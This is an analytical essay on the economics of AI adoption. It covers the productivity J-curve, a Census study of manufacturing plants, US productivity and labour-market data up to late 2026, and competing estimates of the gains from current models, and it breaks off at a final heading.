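McElheran and colleagues think older plants lost the routines that had made them productive. They cite research on an American car factory where line workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to change the process, which helped everyone who later did the same job. According to the survey, older plants that adopted AI cut back on practices like these. In particular, fewer frontline workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to this decline in management. They get that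 share by dividing one percentage loss by another, but percentage losses can't simply be added together, so they don't divide into shares this way. On the logarithmic scale of their regressions, the share is closer to a third.

Other signs of disruption fit this account. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods on hand, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Some of the loss may come from experimentation. An AI system that controls a production line has to try new settings to find better ones, and many will be worse than the old ones. The plant may also keep its old line running as a backup until managers trust the new one.

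In firms with several plants, the benefits of AI may appear at plants that have not adopted it. When one plant adopted AI, output per worker at its non-adopting sister plants was about 40% higher, estimated by the same instrumental method. That estimate is too large to take literally. But if the direction is right, looking only at the adopting plant would overstate the loss to the firm.

### Building hidden capital or destroying it

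The manufacturing study supports the pattern of an early dip followed by growth, but it supports the model of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson less directly than the shared name suggests. In their model, the dip is a measurement error, and the firm in the example was as productive as ever during its redesign. McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses in manufacturing to costly disruption and "not just mismeasurement". The plants were producing less, and some of their effort was wasted.

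The older plants may have lost intangible capital, which statisticians had never counted, by letting their whiteboards and production meetings lapse. In the equation, this loss shrinks U, so measured productivity falls just as it would if the plant were investing heavily. A plant that is building hidden capital can expect a return later, but one that has lost it has to rebuild it or find a substitute just to regain its earlier productivity.

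McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms. That could apply equally to language models, but we can't infer much about them from the sizes of the manufacturers' loss and recovery. A model that reads invoices needs no robots or half-finished stock, and it is already trained, whereas a factory's vision system has to be trained on that factory's own products. An accounts department could therefore avoid much of what the manufacturers went through. But its equivalent of the whiteboard is what experienced clerks know, such as which suppliers send invoices twice. If the firm lets those clerks go before anyone has written this down, it will suffer from the loss much as the older plants did.

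### Can the J-curve excuse any result?

An economist who believes in the J-curve can take a rise in productivity after firms adopt AI as a sign that the technology works, and a fall or no change as a sign that firms are investing and the gains will come later. Almost any early evidence therefore fits the theory. Barr (2026) gives an example in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, a framework for investors and company strategists. He answers the question of where the return on AI spending is with "it is there, but delayed", and adds that for major technologies the delay can last 20 to 30 years. But his own model is more specific. It predicts costs in the first 12 to 18 months and value over 24 to 42 months, so it could turn out to be wrong.

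A weak technology would also have a small effect on productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson acknowledge this rival explanation and cite the economist Robert Gordon, who doubted that recent inventions would do as much for growth as older ones had. Their historical examples don't limit how long the gains could take to appear. They mention a half-century of stagnant wages during the British industrial revolution and a lag of a generation for electrification. Someone who expects a large gain from AI could use these precedents to defend that expectation into the 2060s.

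In the equation, the error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast hidden investment grows, which limits how much a J-curve can hide. Suppose AI were raising productivity by one percentage point a year and the official figures showed none of it. Hidden investment would have to rise by 1% of output every year, reaching 5% of output in the fifth year, as if one worker in twenty worked only on redesign. If the earlier investments had meanwhile begun to earn 25% a year, as in the example, the figure would be more than 8%, because their uncounted returns would raise measured growth and more hidden investment would be needed to offset them. A J-curve can easily hide a gain of this size for a year or two, but to hide it for a decade, firms would have to divert a share of their workforce too large to go unnoticed.

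Other observations could separate a good technology in its early years from a weak one:

- **Staff time.** A firm that is investing can point to the people who are rewriting procedures, cleaning up data and training colleagues, and there should be enough of them to account for the missing output. A firm that has bought licences and changed nothing else has no hidden asset to wait for.
- **Firms with the same model.** If the technology is good, firms that spent more on reorganising should eventually pull ahead of similar firms that use the same AI. If it is weak, they will have spent more and gained nothing.
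- **The size of the return.** A late gain is not enough if it fails to repay the dip. In the example, sales of 105 after the redesign would give the expected return of 25% on the 20 units invested. Sales of 101 would give 5%, and the firm would have done better to put its money elsewhere.
- **Later adopters.** Like the Japanese factories that electrified late, firms that start later should have shorter and shallower dips. If the tenth firm in an industry struggles as much as the first, the trouble probably lies in the technology.
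- **Gains without a new model.** Productivity should keep rising in a firm that goes on using the same model, as its staff learn to work with it.

The manufacturing study can answer some of this. It shows visible investment in robots and faster growth among the survivors, but it gives no figure for the total return on manufacturers' spending and can't follow a plant that kept the same AI system throughout. Such studies also take years. The Census Bureau asked plants about their AI use in 2021, and McElheran and colleagues published their first draft in 2025. A study of the models firms were using in November 2026, done the same way, would appear around 2030.

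## The American economy four years after ChatGPT

National statistics on jobs, prices and productivity come out within weeks or months, much sooner than studies of individual factories. Economists therefore have four years of figures since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which they can use to look for the effects of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the American central bank, review these figures and find a boom in investment, noticeable effects on some prices, and small effects on jobs and productivity (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

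Carollo and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, before that autumn's models came out. They think that AI has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, that it will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still ahead.

### How many firms use AI, and for how much of the day

AI use is growing quickly, according to Carollo and colleagues, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The main official source is a Census Bureau survey that asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one,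 so figures from before and after the change can't be joined into one trend.

About 9% of firms used AI in the middle of 2025, under the survey's old wording. Under the new wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, a trade publication, cites a government working paper that puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. Large firms use AI more than small ones. About a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it in the summer of 2026, according to Census data compiled in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. The share of firms therefore understates how many people work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around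 the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Firms have become good at predicting their own AI adoption. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than that were. In the first half of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, so businesses were not planning a sudden jump.

Workers report more use than firms do. About 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). But people used it in slightly under 6% of all working hours, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish news article on a San Francisco Fed analysis. If the 41% work average hours, they use AI for about one hour in seven, or a little over an hour a day.

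That last figure matters because these people already have the tools. Perhaps only an hour of their day contains work that suits AI, which would support the sceptics. Or perhaps their jobs haven't been reorganised around AI, like a factory that put an electric motor in the basement but kept its old layout, which would support the adoption camp. The number of hours is consistent with either explanation.

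### Data centres and prices

AI has changed investment more than any other national economic figure. The New York Fed (2026) estimates that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, counted about $1.5 trillion in announced plans for data centres, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

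This spending raises gross domestic product (GDP) when it happens, even if the data centres are never put to good use. The increase is smaller than the headline amounts suggest, because American firms import much of the equipment and statisticians subtract imports. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade. They found that these items contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that the trade adjustment cancelled much of the gain in quarters when imports rose sharply.

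Prices have risen for the things data centres need, such as memory chips, and the increases have spread to consumer goods. Smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record, according to *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Software has become more expensive too. The Richmond Fed calculated that software, which makes up a little over 1% of consumer spending, at one point added more than 0.15 percentage points to annual inflation. Carollo and colleagues judge that the combined effects have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

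Some of the software inflation may be a measurement error. The price index the Richmond Fed used does not adjust software for quality, so if a program costs 10% more because it now includes an AI assistant, the whole increase counts as inflation. This error would also hide some of AI's benefit, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by prices. When they overstate the price increase, they understate real output.

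Federal Reserve officials disagree about what to expect next. Kevin Warsh, the chairman, said in November 2026 that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He did not mention inflation, which many of his colleagues blame partly on data-centre construction. Both views could be right, since the construction comes before most of the use of AI.

### Profits at the firms that buy AI

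Companies have so far reported little profit from using AI. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds no sign of AI in the profit margins of the S&P 493, the companies in the S&P 500 other than the seven technology giants, although they spend heavily on it (Slok, 2026). Margins in health care have halved since 2015, and those of companies that sell everyday consumer goods have stayed near 6%. In June, Slok (2026) had argued that the value of AI companies depends entirely on these margins eventually rising.

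Profit margins are useful to investors but are a poor measure of productivity. If one supermarket halves its bookkeeping costs, its profits rise. If every supermarket does so, competition lowers prices, so shoppers benefit and margins stay the same. A J-curve would also hold margins down for a while. Margins in health care began falling years before ChatGPT, so other forces can easily hide an early effect of AI.

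In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders of typical American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives said AI had made their firms more productive, but the gains in the firms' own figures were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains also seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. Slok's charts would not show the gains of a firm that used AI to sell more at the same margin.

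### A pickup that began before firms used AI

The small role that Carollo and colleagues assign to AI is surprising at first, because American productivity growth has sped up. Output per hour worked has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over nearly seven years, the extra 0.7 points a year have made output per hour almost 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

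Carollo and colleagues think the improvement in productivity mostly reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. They argue that the improvement came before enough people were using the technology to raise national productivity.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), research for the Kansas City Fed, finds that productivity has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The timing is probably a coincidence, because hardly any firms had built the chatbot into their work by then, and two and a half years later only about 9% said they used AI to produce goods or services.

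A second check is to compare industries, since AI should help most in those best suited to it. Çakır Melek and Miller found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the improvement. Industries that use more AI grew faster, but this explains little of the national change. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect, with information, finance and professional services at the top and construction and hospitality among the lowest. Productivity grew faster at the top, but the differences between the groups have been fairly steady over time, when they should be widening if AI were the cause.

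Researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the GDP figures, got a more favourable result. The baseline model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, though the link was less robust in an alternative model.

The timing argument is better evidence about what started the improvement than about what has kept it going. If the original causes faded during 2025 and AI took their place, the national total would look the same as if nothing had changed. Realtid reports that the San Francisco Fed's analysis puts AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Although that is modest compared with most people's hopes for AI, it is equivalent to about 35 to 70 percent of the 0.7-point improvement.

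### Brynjolfsson's case that the take-off has begun

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* that the take-off in productivity was finally visible. Ma (2026) explains his reasoning in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. If the economy was growing that fast with so few additional workers, each worker must have been producing more.

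Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. He concluded that firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase", when their earlier spending begins to yield returns, but said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

The revision explains only a small part of the 2.7% rise. It removed 403,000 jobs from a total of about 159 million, which adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in output per job. Official figures soon confirmed that 2025 had been a good year for productivity. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a trade-press summary of the government's release, gives growth of 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, but 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average.

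The harder question is whether AI was responsible. Several other things were raising output per worker at the same time:

- **Who was working.** The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from industries with low productivity, and that temporary employment fell sharply. Imagine that ninety workers each produce $100 an hour and ten produce $40, an average of $94. If five of the ten leave, the average rises to almost $97, though nobody has become any better at their job.
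- **AI investment.** The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* suggests that spending on data centres, rather than the use of AI, could account for much of the GDP growth.
- **Pandemic hiring.** Technology companies had taken on too many people during the pandemic, and some of their later job cuts only reversed this.

The Decoder also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but the figures he used are public.

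By Brynjolfsson's own theory, early 2026 also seems early for a harvest. Fewer than one firm in five used AI at all then, and most of those used it lightly, so most of the reorganising presumably still lay ahead. An early harvest is more plausible among the "small cohort of power users" he describes, firms that have agents carry out whole sequences of work in hours instead of weeks.

The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, provides better evidence for his side. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics had already noticed that output in information and communication technology was rising while employment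 fell. He thought overhiring could explain the earlier job cuts, but not why they continued through a boom.

The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 5% of output, so its six extra points of growth add about 0.3 points to national growth. But the sector also includes the data centres that sell AI to everyone else. A data centre that sells twice as much computing with the same staff doubles its output per worker, even if its customers get nothing useful done with it. The sector's figures therefore combine gains from using AI with growth in sales of AI.

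Later data provide part of the confirmation that Brynjolfsson asked for. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than his 1.4% baseline average but slower than the 2.8% growth during 2025.

### Young workers

If AI were replacing people, the effect might appear in labour market data sooner than in productivity data. Carollo and colleagues call the effects on jobs small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and to workers in a few narrow occupations.

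The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment by age group from late 2022 to mid-2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, with software development and customer service near the top. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to that of people the same age in less exposed ones, or by 16% in a revised version of the paper. Experienced workers in the same occupations did not suffer a similar decline.

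A simple comparison like this could mislead if the firms that employ young programmers were in trouble. The Stanford researchers therefore compared workers within the same firm in the same month. A bad year for the whole company affects the exposed and less exposed jobs alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The method can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only one kind of job, such as a technology company deciding that it hired too many junior programmers in 2021. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, the researchers estimated that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

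Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different result in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for workers whose employers encouraged the use of chatbots and for workers whose employers did not.

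The study found no effect on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time. If that is right, chatbots did not yet save enough time to change how many people an employer needed.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Danish estimates average over workers of all ages and end in 2024, before most firms could use agents that complete long tasks on their own. The Stanford gap concerns one age group and kept growing after 2024. Employers may also have responded by hiring fewer beginners, which would not affect the pay of people who already had jobs. Soto and colleagues cite research that found slower hiring of young workers rather than layoffs.

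The timing argument that Carollo and colleagues apply to productivity also applies to the Stanford result, though. The Stanford researchers measured the employment gap from late 2022, when few firms used generative AI and technology companies were cutting staff for other reasons. Anyone who doubts on these grounds that AI improved productivity has the same reason to doubt that it caused the early part of the employment gap. The later part, after AI use had spread, is more convincing evidence of an effect. Brookings reviewed recent studies and considers the evidence inconclusive overall and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

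Economists have good reason to keep watching even a small group, because a firm that stops hiring junior clerks saves money at once but also stops training its future senior clerks. Researchers at the Atlanta Fed, whose report Realtid also covers, describe the tasks in beginners' jobs as a curriculum that teaches employees the skills that make them productive later.

### What the national figures can decide

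These statistics can rule out the claim that AI has already automated a large part of American office work. Employers reported 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026, about the same as in August, and 7.5 million vacancies. Labour's share of economic output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Replacing people with machines would be expected to lower that share, but it had been declining for decades before ChatGPT.

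The national totals are much less useful for judging what today's models could do if firms used them fully. Suppose workers produce 30% more when they use AI. With AI used in 6% of working hours, national output per hour would rise by 1.8%, or less than half a point a year over four years. If workers produced only 10% more, the rise would be 0.6%, or 0.15 points a year. The two cases would have very different implications for an economy that used AI all day, but in today's statistics they differ by only about 0.3 points a year.

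Ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth are several times larger than that. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third. Growth over the year ending in the third quarter was 2.1%, so it must have averaged only about 1.4% in the first two quarters of that year. Revisions add to the uncertainty. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters, which by itself raised past productivity growth.

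The weak totals mostly describe firms that have hardly started using the models, so they are poor evidence against the adoption camp. They don't support it either, because the models may be of little use in most firms.

Firms and workers who use AI heavily are more informative, but they aren't a random sample. Big firms in knowledge-intensive industries adopt first, and many of them were growing faster than others before AI arrived. A fair test would compare heavy users with their own earlier record, as the manufacturing study did, and would measure finished output rather than the speed of single tasks. Heavy users also tend to do the kind of work that models do best. Even if a software company doubles its output with AI, a hospital or a builder may get much less from the same models, however thoroughly it reorganises.

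## Estimates of the gain if today's models were used everywhere

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. OpenAI tries to measure it by comparing typical ChatGPT users with heavy ones.

OpenAI measured how deeply people use its models by counting the text that its reasoning models generate to work through a problem before answering. It compared only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, so that everyone had the same tools. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning, though their companies were paying for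 both.

Using more reasoning doesn't necessarily produce more value. A student who gives the model logic puzzles uses far more reasoning than a clerk who asks for a two-line reply to a supplier. By OpenAI's measure, average use is highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, perhaps because only enthusiasts there pay $20 a month. OpenAI calls the measure "an imperfect proxy". OpenAI's evidence of value is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would both use more of these features and save more time, so a typical user who copied them might save much less.

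There is slightly better evidence that using AI well is a skill. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users of Claude attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful answers. But people who got little out of Claude may have given up before they became experienced.

OpenAI also sells the product it urges people to use more. Its paper promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, and its measure counts any rise in AI use as progress. The gap between users may still be real, but nobody knows how much economic output seven times as much reasoning would produce, so the figure can't show whether full use would bring a gain like the internet's, automate office work or have a larger effect.

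### Anthropic's 1.8 points a year

In November 2025, Anthropic tried to estimate the effect on output. It sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with Claude's help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours, and Claude cut that time by about 80%. The time saved was 87% for writing invoices and memos but only 20% for checking diagnostic images.

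Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and had Claude estimate how workers divide their time among those tasks. For each occupation, it multiplied each task's share of working time by the natural logarithm of the speed-up and summed the results. If accounts clerks spend a quarter of their time on a task that becomes five times faster, their productivity rises by about 0.40 on this scale (0.25 × ln 5). If clerks earn 1% of all wages, this adds 0.4% to national labour productivity. Anthropic counted tasks that never appeared in the sample as contributing no gain.

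Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across all occupations if every firm adopted it over ten years. This comes close to answering the frozen-progress question, because Anthropic assumed that neither the models nor people's skill at using them would improve. The total gain is equivalent to making about 11% of all paid work five times faster. Software developers account for 19% of the gain.

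The estimate depends heavily on Claude's guesses about how long tasks take. Anthropic tested these guesses on 1,000 software tasks with hours recorded by developers. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the projects. That is respectable, but the test covered only one kind of work, and Claude has no data on how long people spend checking or correcting its answers after a conversation ends. Randomised trials with earlier models mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some found that AI slowed people down.

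Users also report smaller time savings than Claude estimated. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 26% of American adults who use AI at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic assumed an average saving of 80%, and only about one user in four reports a saving close to that or larger.

Hours saved can overstate the benefit even when the estimate of hours is right. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Eli Tyre built software in 70 hours of screen time and had Anthropic's Fable model estimate what it would once have taken to write. The model estimated at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. If Tyre would never have paid $500,000 for the software, it is worth less than that to him.

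### Counting the failures

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and a million requests that customers' own software had sent to Claude. Both samples again gave 1.8 points a year. Anthropic then multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate, which Claude also estimated. This lowered the result to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for requests from software.

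Claude fails more often on longer tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, it succeeded at roughly 60% of software requests that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate fell much more slowly with task length in conversations, where a person could correct it.

Anthropic's adjustment for AI failures is probably too small. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with AI, and the AI succeeds two times in three. A worker who tries the AI and redoes the failures by hand needs 12 minutes plus an average of 20 more, so she works about 1.9 times as fast as she would without AI. Anthropic's formula gives 2.9 times, because it assumes that workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it is effective. An accountant who can't tell in advance which figures the AI will get wrong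 is much closer to the 32-minute case, and she also needs time to find the errors.

The choice of which tasks to count affects the estimate more than this correction does. In the larger sample, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off it chose because it reproduced its earlier estimate of 1.8 points. When it included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimated gain was roughly five points a year. Fifteen conversations in a million are weak evidence that AI can speed up a task across the whole economy. But it seems equally wrong to assume that AI can't help with tasks people seldom bring to a chatbot, since many of them may need company data that a model can get only through integration.

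Even after the correction for failures, an extra percentage point of growth a year for a decade would be a gain comparable to the internet's. Five points would be far more, though still well short of a tenfold acceleration. Anthropic has a commercial interest in large numbers. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, the value of all the world's knowledge work. Anthropic's researchers give a much more modest estimate for existing models, and they published the corrections themselves.

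### Why Acemoglu's estimate is fifteen times smaller

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, relies on Hulten's theorem, as Anthropic does. Under this theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them, so Acemoglu needed only those two numbers.

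The critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that Acemoglu took the share of tasks from other studies. One estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. Another, on computer vision, estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks. Multiplying these gives 4.6% of the economy. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on Acemoglu's first draft, gives his result as a 0.71% rise in total factor productivity over ten years, or 0.07% a year. This implies an average saving of about 15% of a task's cost. A later version of the paper has 0.66%, the figure that Marcus and his co-authors cite.

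Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early experiments had studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have answers that are easy to check. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for those lowered his estimate to less than 0.55%. He still expected roughly that in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

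Anthropic's 1.8 points of labour productivity correspond to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity a year, or 11% over the decade. That is about fifteen times Acemoglu's first estimate, and simple arithmetic shows where the difference comes from:

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Saving on that work, as a share of its total cost | 15% | 48% | 3.1 |
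| Allowance for doing more of the cheaper work | none | doubles the gain | 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity after ten years | 0.7% | 11% | 15 |

The 48% is Anthropic's 80% saving in time multiplied by labour's share of costs, about 60%. The allowance comes from the logarithm, which counts a fivefold speed-up as a gain of 161% instead of 80%. This amounts to assuming that if clerks can process invoices five times as fast, the firm will have five times as many worth processing. Some work does expand this way. A firm that can suddenly afford more software may well order much more of it, but it won't receive more invoices just because it can process them faster.

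Acemoglu's 23% is a forecast of what firms will find profitable, but the frozen-progress question is what would happen if they adopted everything useful. Without the 23% limit, his method gives a gain of about 3% over ten years, which is still much less than the internet's. If firms also saved 48% on each task, the gain would be almost 10%, or nearly one percentage point a year. So the saving on each task matters most, and newer models have probably changed it more than any other input. Acemoglu's sources mostly studied people using early chatbots as assistants, but agents can now complete some of the same tasks by themselves. In METR's pilot, changing only the model made people 1.8 times as fast on one research task.

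His inputs are therefore probably too low for the models of late 2026. His doubt about context-dependent work has held up better, since those models still do worst on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Carollo and colleagues find only small productivity effects so far, but most firms still use AI lightly, so these results can't establish how much full use would add.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Anthropic's calculation is also incomplete because it omits faster scientific research and the kind of reorganisation within firms that produced most of the gain from electric motors. Firms could reorganise around today's models, so both estimates may be too low for a world in which models stop improving. The gain from faster research is harder to estimate because it depends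 on whether today's models can do enough of the research themselves.

### The work that stays slow

Bottleneck tasks, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, limit all of these gains. Suppose a piece of work takes a department 100 hours, and AI makes half of it five times faster. That half now takes 10 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the total falls to 60 hours and output per hour rises by two-thirds. Even if AI did its half instantly, the work would still take 50 hours, so output per hour could at most double.

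| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Rise in output per hour if five times faster | Rise if instant |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10% | 12% |
| 41% | 49% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 257% | 900% |

The table shows why the range of work a model can do matters more than its speed. If the department's AI became ten times faster instead of five, the 60 hours would fall to 55. If it stayed five times faster but could handle another tenth of the work, the total would fall to 52. A tenfold rise in output, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would require AI to do nine-tenths of all work instantly. None of the estimates comes near that for today's models.

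The arithmetic assumes that a product needs every kind of work in fixed amounts. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 points assumes an elasticity of one. In its January calculation, Anthropic also tried 0.5, which turns its formula for each occupation into the same arithmetic as in the department. The gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year. With Claude's failures also counted, the gain was 0.8 points for conversations and 0.6 for requests from software. At an elasticity of 1.5, which lets workers concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most, the gain was between 2.2 and 2.6 points before counting failures.

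At an elasticity of 0.5, failures reduce the gain by only about 0.1 percentage points, because most of the remaining hours are in work that never involved AI. Better reliability on the tasks people already give to Claude would add little. It would matter much more if people responded by giving Claude other tasks or by no longer checking its work. A gain of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points a year would still be good, though somewhat smaller than a gain like the internet's.

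Bottlenecks also affect who gains. Anthropic cites an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because the tasks only people can do become more valuable. For example, a clerk whose software reads every invoice may be worth more to her firm because she can settle many more disputes with suppliers. If AI can later settle the disputes too, the whole job can disappear. Income from work can therefore rise for years as automation spreads and then fall abruptly.

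### What "41% of tasks" measures

Other researchers estimate exposure, the share of work that AI could affect. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School worked with the consultancy Accenture to build an AI model that analysed the tasks in every job category. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs*, they found that AI can already automate or augment 41% of work tasks. Fuller blames clumsy implementation for the lack of disruption so far. He says only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed and that untrained employees use the tools like "glorified Google".

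If the tasks take up 41% of working hours and become five times faster, output per hour rises by 49%, as the table shows. But AI augments a task even if it speeds it up only slightly. If all 41% became a tenth faster, 100 hours of work would take about 96, and output per hour would rise by 4%. The same exposure figure could therefore mean a gain smaller than the internet's or one several times as large.

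Exposure figures also seem to depend a good deal on what researchers count. Daugherty (2023), in *A.I. will potentially impact 40% of your working hours, according to Accenture*, gave almost the same percentage three years earlier for far weaker models, though he counted hours instead of tasks. Accenture has since raised its figure to about half of working hours, including those taken over by physical machines, in a study with the Wharton business school, according to Tech.co's *50% of Working Hours to Be Conducted by AI*. In consumer goods and services, the most affected industry in the study, agents would take over 58% of hours, but half of that would go to physical agents, which today's language models can't supply.

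Counting the tasks that AI can help with can understate or overstate how much of a job it can do. Anthropic's January analysis found that Claude could help with only two of a data-entry worker's nine tasks, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of the day. Claude could help with half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not with the laboratory work that takes the most time. Anthropic therefore calculated the share of the working day that Claude could complete successfully, which is a better guide to whether a job could disappear. This measure is still based on what people have asked a chatbot to do, so it doesn't show what the same model could do if a firm connected it to everything it needed.

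### How many jobs could go

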